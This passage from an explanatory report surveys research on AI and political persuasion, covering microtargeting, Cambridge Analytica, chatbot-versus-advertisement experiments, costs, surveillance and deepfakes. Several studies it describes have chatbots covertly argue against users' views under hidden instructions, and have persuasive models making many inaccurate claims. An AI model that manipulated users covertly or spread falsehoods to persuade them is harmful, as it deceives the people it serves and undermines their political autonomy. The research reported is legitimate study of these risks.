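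Advertising can therefore be worth buying even if its average effect is tiny and it does not decide the election. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertisements changed turnout enough to affect the 2016 result, since $8.9 million of advertising had so little effect on turnout four years later.

### How microtargeting works

An average effect of zero could hide people who respond strongly to the right message. Microtargeting is an attempt to find those people and send each the message that suits them. A party campaigning against a fuel tax might do this in four steps.

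1. Collect data. The party starts with the official list of voters and adds shopping records from a data broker, names from its own petitions and visits to its website.
2. Predict traits. It asks a few thousand voters what they think about the tax, then trains a statistical model to guess the opinions of everyone else from their age, address and purchases.
3. Choose a message. Commuters hear what the tax would cost them each month. People whom the model classes as worried about fairness hear that the rich will hardly notice it.
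4. Deliver it. The party uploads a list of names to a social network, which finds the matching accounts. It can also ask the network to find other users who resemble the people on the list.

Errors at any step reduce the benefit of targeting. Suppose the right message persuades 4 per cent of the people who see it, the wrong one persuades 1 per cent, and a good general message persuades 3 per cent of everyone. If the model classifies 80 per cent of voters correctly, targeting persuades 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 per cent, slightly more than the general message. If it classifies only 60 per cent correctly, targeting persuades 2.8 per cent, and the party would do better to send everyone the general message. Targeting also gains nothing if commuters and everyone else find the same argument most convincing.

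Campaigns use targeted advertising less for persuasion than its reputation suggests. In the data that Allcott and colleagues collected on Facebook, 62 per cent of the political advertisements people saw reached them through uploaded lists, website visits or resemblance to people on a list. But most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters. Forty-six per cent asked for donations and only 26 per cent tried to persuade, while undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had already decided. Removing only the list-based advertisements had no reliable effect.

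### Cambridge Analytica

Much of the fear of microtargeting comes from Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on Trump's 2016 campaign and closed in 2018. The case involved a serious breach of privacy, but nobody has ever proved the claim that the company influenced voters. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated the company and its British parent, SCL Elections, and set out its final findings in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

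The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, whose Facebook personality quiz app was used by about 300,000 people. At the time, Facebook let an app collect information about its users' friends unless those friends had changed their privacy settings, so Kogan's app gathered data on up to 87 million people. By comparing users' quiz answers with the pages they had "liked", Kogan could predict the personalities of friends who had not taken the quiz.

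In June 2014, Kogan's company agreed to sell this information to SCL. The information eventually covered about 30 million American voters. SCL matched them by name, date of birth and location with the voter lists and consumer records it already had. A month before the agreement, Facebook had refused Kogan's request for extended access to user data, but it did not cut off the app. Investigators later found data in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, with little sign of effective security.

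These facts are enough to show harm to privacy. Most people in the database had never heard of the quiz and could not have agreed to let a political consultancy buy their profiles. Facebook paid a fine of £500,000 in Britain, and American regulators approved one of $5 billion, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*.

The evidence that the company swayed voters is far weaker. It claimed to hold more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Its analysts mostly used free, widely available software. Their predictions worked fairly well for people whose data had trained the models but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff privately doubted what their managers were telling clients. The ICO suspected that someone had used at least some of the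 data in the 2016 campaign, but could not establish which data or where.

The company's effect on votes is unknown because nobody compared the voters it targeted with similar voters it did not target. The ICO was enforcing data protection law and did not try to measure persuasion. Several senior figures refused interviews, and some of the seized equipment was damaged or encrypted. The later field experiments make a large effect unlikely, but they tested other campaigns.

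The ICO also found that the company took no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early work on data from the UK Independence Party. Many newspapers treated this as clearing everybody. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and that well-informed critics had never made that allegation. The ICO had fined two of the campaigns for leaving, Vote Leave and Leave.EU, for other breaches.

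### Does targeting beat one good message?

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested microtargeting without generative AI. They showed a range of messages to a sample of Americans and used machine learning to predict which message would work best for which people. They then compared targeted messages with the single best message and with messages chosen at random. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70 per cent more persuasive than the alternatives.

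This gain came from fairly crude targeting. MIT Sloan reports that choosing a message by one characteristic of the recipient worked as well as choosing it by several, such as ideology, age and moral values. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." The gain also depended on the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) note in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that even randomly chosen messages changed opinions on a universal basic income, but only targeted ones clearly did so on an immigration policy.

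Generative AI removes one practical obstacle, because it can write a new message for every voter. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a website that put participants' personal details into the instructions for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four policies. Some participants got a message based on up to nine of their real characteristics, some got one written for a different kind of person, and others got the most persuasive general message GPT-4 could write. The table shows how far each type of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

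| Policy | Correct details | Wrong details | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the general ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Using more personal details did not help either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people. Alternatively, GPT-4's messages may have relied on stereotypes or wrong assumptions about what different groups believe, in which case a better model might succeed.

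Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reached a more worrying conclusion. British participants rated real political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the wording suited their openness to experience, a personality trait that reflects how much someone prefers novelty to the familiar. The researchers then had two language models rewrite advertisements for people with high or low openness. The advantage of matching was too small to be statistically reliable with GPT-3, but it was small but clear with the newer ChatGPT.

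They calculated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. They counted participants as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement rose above the middle of a five-point scale, but people can rate an advertisement as convincing without changing their opinion or their vote. In later experiments by much the same team, pop-up warnings about targeting did not remove the advantage of matched advertisements (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

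The two results conflict less than they seem to. Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched messages with badly matched ones, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts's main comparison was with a good general message. In Hackenburg and Margetts's data, messages tailored to correct details also did better on average than those tailored to wrong ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Bad matching may hurt a message more than good matching helps it. If so, a campaign with a strong general message would gain little from targeting and could do worse if it matched messages badly.

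Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Later tests have not settled the matter:

- *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, published in 2025, found that AI-written messages moved American opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, but that tailored ones were not clearly better than a single general message.
- Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested commercial advertisements. AI and human experts did equally well when they wrote for a particular personality, with 51 per cent of choices going to the AI versions. For general appeals, such as citing an authority, the AI versions won 59 per cent of choices.
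- *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) measured donations to charity. Personalised appeals raised more than general ones in one experiment but not in another, while appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse in both.

Some researchers have found that personalisation has a consistent advantage. In four studies with 1,788 participants, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages personalised by ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalised messages. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still described the findings as divided. None of these experiments measured votes in a real election. Personalisation may also work differently in a conversation, where a chatbot can adapt to each reply.

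### More versions, more languages, more tests

The newer results suggest that AI helps campaigns more by writing good general messages than by tailoring them. It also lets small campaigns do things that only large ones could afford. For example, a council candidate in a city with a dozen common languages can produce a leaflet in all of them within hours. Such leaflets may spread falsehoods in communities that few fact-checkers serve, but they may also give those communities their first information about a local election. After three years of investigating misuse, the ICO still welcomed digital campaigning because it can reach groups that traditional campaigns miss.

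Campaigns can also write more versions of a message and test which works best. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. It was hard to predict which advertisements would persuade, so campaigns that could afford to test them had an advantage. The experiments took place in 2018 and 2020, before campaigns had chatbots.

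Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign's messages persuade 2 per cent of viewers on average, and that their effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The best of five messages will typically persuade about 2.6 per cent, and the best of 100 about 3.3 per cent. If AI makes it practical to write 100 versions instead of five, the campaign could gain about a quarter more votes from the same advertising.

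But a campaign first has to find the best version, and that is still expensive. The campaigns in Hewitt and colleagues' archive used about 800 respondents for each advertisement, so testing 100 versions at that rate would take 80,000 people. With fewer people, the version that scores best may have done so by chance. A campaign could use a language model to predict how voters would react, but the prediction would be only as good as the model's representation of them, which Hackenburg and Margetts found reason to doubt in GPT-4. *Misinformation reloaded* also points out that generative AI does not improve the systems that deliver an advertisement to a particular person.

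Language models may make the biggest difference to the second step of microtargeting, predicting traits. Computers could already do this with the right data. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which a model with access to 300 of a person's Facebook likes predicted their personality more accurately than their spouse did. A language model can work from ordinary writing, without the quiz, app and access to private likes that Kogan needed. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues used several language models to infer attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators.

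### Harms that need no persuasion

A profile can hurt someone even if no advertisement changes their mind. In 2018 the ICO fined Emma's Diary, a British service for pregnant women and new mothers, £140,000 for selling information about more than a million people for the Labour Party to use in the 2017 election campaign. The company had broken the trust of women who turned to it for advice and gave it details of their pregnancies and children.

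Targeting can also exclude people from services, even without generative AI. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and was able to hide it from Black, Hispanic and Asian American users. People excluded in this way can miss the chance to apply for a flat without knowing it. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users similar to their existing customers.

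Governments and police forces can use the same material for surveillance. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Geofeedia had been selling police a service for following protests through social media posts. Such tools mostly searched by place and keyword, so somebody still had to read the results, and the time this took protected most people. If an official needs 15 minutes to read one person's posts, checking a million people takes 250,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 140 people.

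A language model can read all those posts in days, including slang, irony and other languages that a keyword search would miss. This is a larger change than anything AI has done for advertising, because surveillance doesn't need the cooperation of the person being watched. Governments have begun to use AI this way. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas.

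Even an accurate system would make many mistakes on this scale. Suppose that 1,000 of the million people have broken a rule, and that the software flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent. Most of these people might never learn of the mistake if officials checked each case carefully, but if officials relied on the software, these people could lose a visa, a job or a benefit because of something they had not written or had meant as a joke.

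Nobody has measured how much harm of this kind AI has added. Agencies rarely publish their error rates, and people often do not learn why an application failed. People are also producing more revealing text, because they tell chatbots about their health, debts and quarrels. When Velez and colleagues recruited people to try a new chatbot, they asked those who already used one to bring that chatbot's summary of their preferences. Cambridge Analytica had to infer what people were like from the pages they had liked, but a chatbot company may have people's own detailed accounts of themselves, which a thief could steal or a court could order the company to hand over.

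## Are chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertising?

In experiments, chatbots were at first only as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but newer models have been more persuasive. A chatbot can answer objections and keep talking for as long as the other person does, while an advertisement gives every viewer the same words. Human canvassers can also answer objections, but a campaign has to find and train them. One program can hold thousands of conversations at once for a few cents each. Outside experiments, though, a campaign still has to persuade voters to talk to a chatbot.

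### Tests against real campaign videos

In May 2025, Chen and colleagues reported two experiments with 10,417 people in total. The first was about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge local residents. Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued that they should. The chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was instructed to listen, show sympathy and answer objections. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. A comparison group watched an unrelated video.

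The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. Whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or as an AI made no difference. The second experiment covered three issues and compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds instead of with a teacher. The chatbot still had no clear advantage, and the advertisements did slightly better on one measure.

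The next generation of models was more persuasive than the advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. The table shows how many percentage points the chatbots and the video advertisements moved opinion in August 2025, relative to a group that received no persuasion.

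| Position argued for | Chatbots (average) | Human video |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| No rise in the minimum wage to 15 dollars an hour | 13.6 | 5.9 (adjusted) |

The result on tuition fees is the stronger evidence of the two, because participants were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot or watch the video. On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used a figure of 9.7 points from the 2025 study. They then gave more weight to the earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which reduced the figure to 5.9. That is a surprisingly large change, given that the two groups differed only slightly on average, but the chatbots' 13.6 points is higher than even the unadjusted 9.7.

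In November 2025 the researchers tested four models, three of them new, this time without advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. In both rounds they measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the newer models' larger effects last as long as the older models' did. All of these models are now at least a year old.

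### A short video and a seven-turn conversation

These experiments compare one advertisement with one conversation, which is useful to a campaign deciding which to buy but does not show that the chatbots' arguments are better. In August 2025, the typical conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. Conversations of the same length took an average of nine minutes in a British experiment (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants therefore probably spent about ten times as long with the chatbots as with the advertisements.

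In the earlier study, the chatbots only matched the videos and typically wrote fewer than 300 words. The newer models may have done better partly because they wrote more. The researchers also changed the instructions, so the improvement cannot be due entirely to the models.

An experiment with expert debaters suggests that the amount of text matters a great deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to persuade British participants in text chats. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds. AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54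 words and took about 95 seconds.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Coaching reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. The lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

A conversation differs from an advertisement in interactivity as well as length. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4.5 write a 200-word persuasive message for some participants and hold a conversation with others. The message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 10.5, though the conversation also contained more text. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. With nearly 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could detect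 differences that a smaller experiment might miss.

The two research groups report their results in different units. Chen and colleagues counted how many more people ended up supporting a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the average movement on a scale from 0 to 100. A person who goes from 20 to 30 on that scale has moved ten points but still disagrees, so ten points on one measure can mean something quite different from ten points on the other.

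### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to estimate how much each variation added to the change in agreement.

| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
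|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Sending the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade most, using more than 56,000 earlier conversations and their results. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. People who want a persuasive chatbot therefore don't need a leading AI company's best model or its permission.

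Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point to a persuasive effect of about 8.5 points. This information included participants' opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. Personal data was not much more useful in conversations, where the models could adapt to each person's replies, than it had been in written messages.

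Facts seemed to matter most. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and models made the most claims when told to use evidence. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, however, instructions to use evidence increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but reduced GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative. This may be because chatbots made such suggestions to people who already seemed convinced.

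Models that made more claims also made more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims using an AI model whose ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers, and judged 81 per cent of the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

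The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. They still do harm, because a person can leave a persuasive conversation with several false beliefs, including some about matters that do not affect their vote. These accuracy figures come from models released by early 2025, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

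### Candidates and petitions

Most of these experiments were about policies, on which many people have no firm view. Changing people's minds about candidates is harder. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a study of three national elections by David Rand and colleagues. Before the 2024 American presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertising measured in 2016 and 2020, according to Science in Poland. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison is indirect, because the advertising figures came from other studies with different participants and settings. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect".

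Chatbots moved voters further in Canada and Poland than in the United States, shifting opposition supporters by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The difference fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation that campaigning has weak effects in American general elections because most voters already know which party they prefer. In Canada, the effect fell by more than half when the chatbot could not use facts. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, although the researchers had told every model to stick to facts. All participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

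Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

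Instructing the chatbot to use facts worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting people to sign the petition. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using chatbots to mobilise its own supporters than to win over opponents. However, voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and these participants were already being paid to take part.

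### The cost of a persuaded voter

A message that persuades more people can still be a worse buy if it costs more to deliver. The measure that combines the two is

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ persuasion effect

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one person by chatbot and by advertising in their 2025 study. For advertising, they used campaign practitioners' price of 50 dollars per thousand views. Their video had an effect of 5 percentage points after five weeks, but they expected a real advertisement to do far less. They therefore used the lowest estimate from their twelve experts, that 1 per cent of the effect would remain. That is 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views, at a cost of 100 dollars.

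For the chatbot, the researchers assumed that the full 5-point effect would remain, so one conversation in 20 would persuade someone. The cost per conversation depended on the recruitment method.

| Method of recruitment | Cost per conversation (US dollars) | Cost per persuaded voter (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | 2.39 | 48 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering 1 dollar to take part | 2.64 | 53 |
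| Advertisements on Meta offering no payment | 3.68 | 74 |

On these figures, a chatbot costs between about half and three-quarters as much as advertising per persuaded voter. But the comparison reduces the advertisement's effect by 99 per cent and doesn't reduce the chatbot's. The next table shows each method's cost in dollars per persuaded voter for different shares of the 5-point effect. For advertising, the experts' median answer was 14 per cent and their highest was 60 per cent.

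| Share of the effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 | 48–74 |
| 60 per cent | 2 | 80–123 |
| 14 per cent | 7 | 341–526 |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 4,780–7,360 |

Chen and colleagues in effect compared the advertisement in the bottom row with the chatbot in the top row, and acknowledged that this could overstate the chatbot's value. If the median expert is right about advertising, an advertisement costs about 7 dollars per persuaded voter, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost even in its best case. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view, so it has to be 48 to 74 times as effective to match advertising's cost per persuaded voter. Even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, advertising is cheaper if it keeps more than about 2 per cent of its own.

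The chatbot would probably keep more of its effect than an ad would, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot have to read its replies and type their own, whereas someone waiting for a YouTube video can look away. It is unlikely to keep all of its effect, because the people who came from Meta engaged less than the paid survey participants. Of the 102 who started a conversation for a dollar, 29 wrote only one message. Leaving out those 29 raises the cost from 53 dollars to about 73.

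The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of advertising. According to Google, YouTube advertisements of this kind cost 2.70 to 8.10 dollars per thousand views. At those prices, an advertisement would cost about 5 to 16 dollars per persuaded voter, even with Chen and colleagues' 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues used a higher price, an average that practitioners estimated from recent costs in the 2024 campaign, to avoid overstating the value of advertising.

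The 7-dollar figure is also open to doubt. It implies that 1,000 dollars of advertising persuades about 140 voters, but Allcott and colleagues could rule out returns above 30 net votes per 1,000 dollars for online advertising at the end of the 2020 presidential race. The earlier estimate for television was six. Chen and colleagues' 100 dollars per persuaded voter implies ten, so their harsh discount may be about right for a presidential election. But the 5-point effect was on opinions about tuition fees, and a change in those opinions often does not change a vote. The same is true for people who talked to the chatbot, so its effect on votes would need a large discount too.

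Newer models do somewhat better. On tuition fees, they had one and a half times the effect of the video. If that advantage lasted for five weeks, a conversation would have an effect of about 7.5 points, and the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between 32 and 49 dollars. That is still more than four times the cost of advertising, which is 7 dollars at the median expert's estimate. The chatbot figure again assumes that the chatbot loses none of its effect outside the experiment.

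### Getting people to talk

Even a campaign with plenty of money would run short of people willing to talk to its chatbot. If it paid all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active US users to talk to it, it would persuade about 5,500 of them, on Chen and colleagues' assumptions.

Meta reaches far more people, but few of them respond. Fewer than one in 100 users who saw the advertisement offering a dollar (73 of 8,253) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would cost roughly $4 million and produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A real campaign might get a lower response, because a university ran these advertisements and people tend to answer universities more readily than other senders.

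YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would cost about 2.1 million dollars at the practitioners' price. The ads would persuade 21,000 voters if 1 per cent of the survey effect remained and 294,000 if 14 per cent did. Advertising does not depend on volunteers, so a campaign can buy more of it quickly.

AI makes conversation much cheaper. A typical 14-minute chat with one of the debaters would cost 7 pounds at their basic wage of 30 pounds an hour, compared with about 5 cents in computing for one of Chen and colleagues' chatbot conversations. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI also raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children in text chats as professional canvassers did. But a canvasser can knock on the door of someone who would never answer an advertisement for a political chatbot, so a campaign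 that replaced its canvassers with chatbots might have far fewer conversations.

### Persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Recruitment would not be a problem if the persuasion took place inside chatbots that people already use for other things. More than a billion people use them, and a company that wanted to influence its users would already be paying for their conversations, so the added cost of persuading someone would be close to zero.

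Velez and colleagues tested this in a 2026 field experiment. They built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

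The researchers recorded support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote in an imaginary referendum. One open conversation moved that vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by about 1 point, with a margin of error from -1.6 to +3.7. A more precise measure that combined three questions did show an effect of the hidden persuasion, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

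Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users with the altered chatbot had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, four in ten of the group never encountered the subject, and it appeared in only about 3.4 per cent of their conversations. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. Conversations about abortion or immigration were much rarer.

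The rarity of the arguments does not fully explain the result, since users who gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. A passing remark was probably too weak to change their minds. The sentences that mentioned a basic income came to about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. These users' opinions moved about five times as far as in the eight-week experiment, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore persuade users when they are discussing the subject itself.

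Some users also noticed the persuasion. Those with the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it noticeably less during the experiment. Suspicion may also weaken the persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when the researchers had led them to see it as partisan. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more users, but it would also be easier to catch.

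A chatbot's best opportunity to persuade comes when people bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These are small shares of a very large number of conversations. People who start conversations about politics are probably more interested in it than most, and so harder to persuade, but those who ask how to vote may not have decided.

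The experiment may overstate or understate how persuasive a company's chatbot could be. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so they may have given the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary users would. Many Americans also have no fixed opinion on a basic income, and Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election. But a determined company could train its model to persuade, instead of just adding a paragraph of instructions, and it would have years rather than weeks to influence users.

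A campaign that does not own a chatbot can do none of this, but it can try to influence the web pages that chatbots use for their answers, which is called generative engine optimisation. Velez and colleagues did not test this, but they think it could have a larger effect than their hidden instructions.

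## What has generative AI done in real elections?

Before the 2024 elections, many journalists and researchers predicted that deepfakes would be widespread. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested this prediction for the Knight First Amendment Institute by reviewing all 78 cases of AI use that *WIRED* had collected from that year's elections worldwide. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive and estimated the cost of making similar content without AI.

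Of the 78 cases, 39 showed no intent to deceive. The most common purpose, in 19 cases, was to improve a campaign's own material. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read out messages he typed at public events. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to deliver news critical of the government, so that it could not retaliate against a real presenter. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but four of them were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

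They estimate that hiring a video editor, Photoshop expert or voice actor to make each deceptive item would cost a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the collection turned out to use a hired actor and no AI.

Cheap fakes were also far more common than AI-made content. The News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, found seven times as many of them among the falsehoods it recorded about the 2024 US election. In one, somebody slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. An Indian fact-checker handled about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

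Where cheap fakes outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one, AI increased the number of known fakes by at most about 14 per cent. At 20 to one, the increase was at most 5 per cent. It was smaller if some AI fakes replaced cheap fakes that would otherwise have been made. These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, and they do not measure how many people saw each one.

In the best-known American case, a robocall in January 2024 used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the call, but nobody knows how many of them didn't vote because of it. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million, and it enforces its rules on such calls whether or not they use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call was a fixed recording,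 so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. It also could have worked only on people who believed the president was calling to ask them not to vote.

### Production, distribution and demand

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that getting people to see and believe a falsehood was always harder than making one, and that AI helps with neither. Partisans look for material that fits what they already think and are not very critical of it, so old footage and even video game clips can work as propaganda. Opponents are likely to reject a hostile story however realistic it looks, so more forgeries compete for the attention of much the same partisan audience.

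Earlier alarms give their view some support. People expected a wave of AI disinformation after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and again after Meta released LLaMA in 2023, but Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion from either model. They accept that their argument may apply best to close, polarised races in which the leading parties can reach voters equally well. Partisans there may already have as much misinformation as they want. The argument may apply less well in a country where one side has few ways to reach voters.

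Their cost estimates are less convincing for large operations, because they show only that a forger could have made any one of 39 items cheaply by hand. Every extra item made by hand adds to the cost, while AI can produce it for almost nothing. Suppose an operation wants to post 50,000 differently worded comments in ten languages. At two minutes per comment, people would need about 1,700 hours to write them, nearly a year of full-time work for one person, and the operation would have to find writers in all ten languages. A language model could do the job in hours.

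Using AI to write comments can also help an operation distribute them. Platforms look for groups of accounts that post identical text, so an operation that pastes the same comment everywhere may soon lose its accounts. If, for example, 10 per cent of identical comments and 40 per cent of comments varied by AI got past the filters, the operation would get four times as many visible comments from the same posting effort, without gaining any followers.

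The argument about demand is stronger, since nobody has to read the extra comments. But a large number of comments may be meant to make an opinion look popular, and readers can get that impression without looking for it or agreeing with them.

### Taiwan and India

In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) found this use of AI in interviews with 72 people about political communication in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. In Taiwan they spoke to people who try to counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to consultants, influencers and others who make online content. They divided the AI portrayals of candidates into four types.

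| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Soft fake, such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | Auth fake, which the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
| Hostile | Deep roast, such as opponents' faces in a comic film scene | Deepfake in the narrow sense, such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

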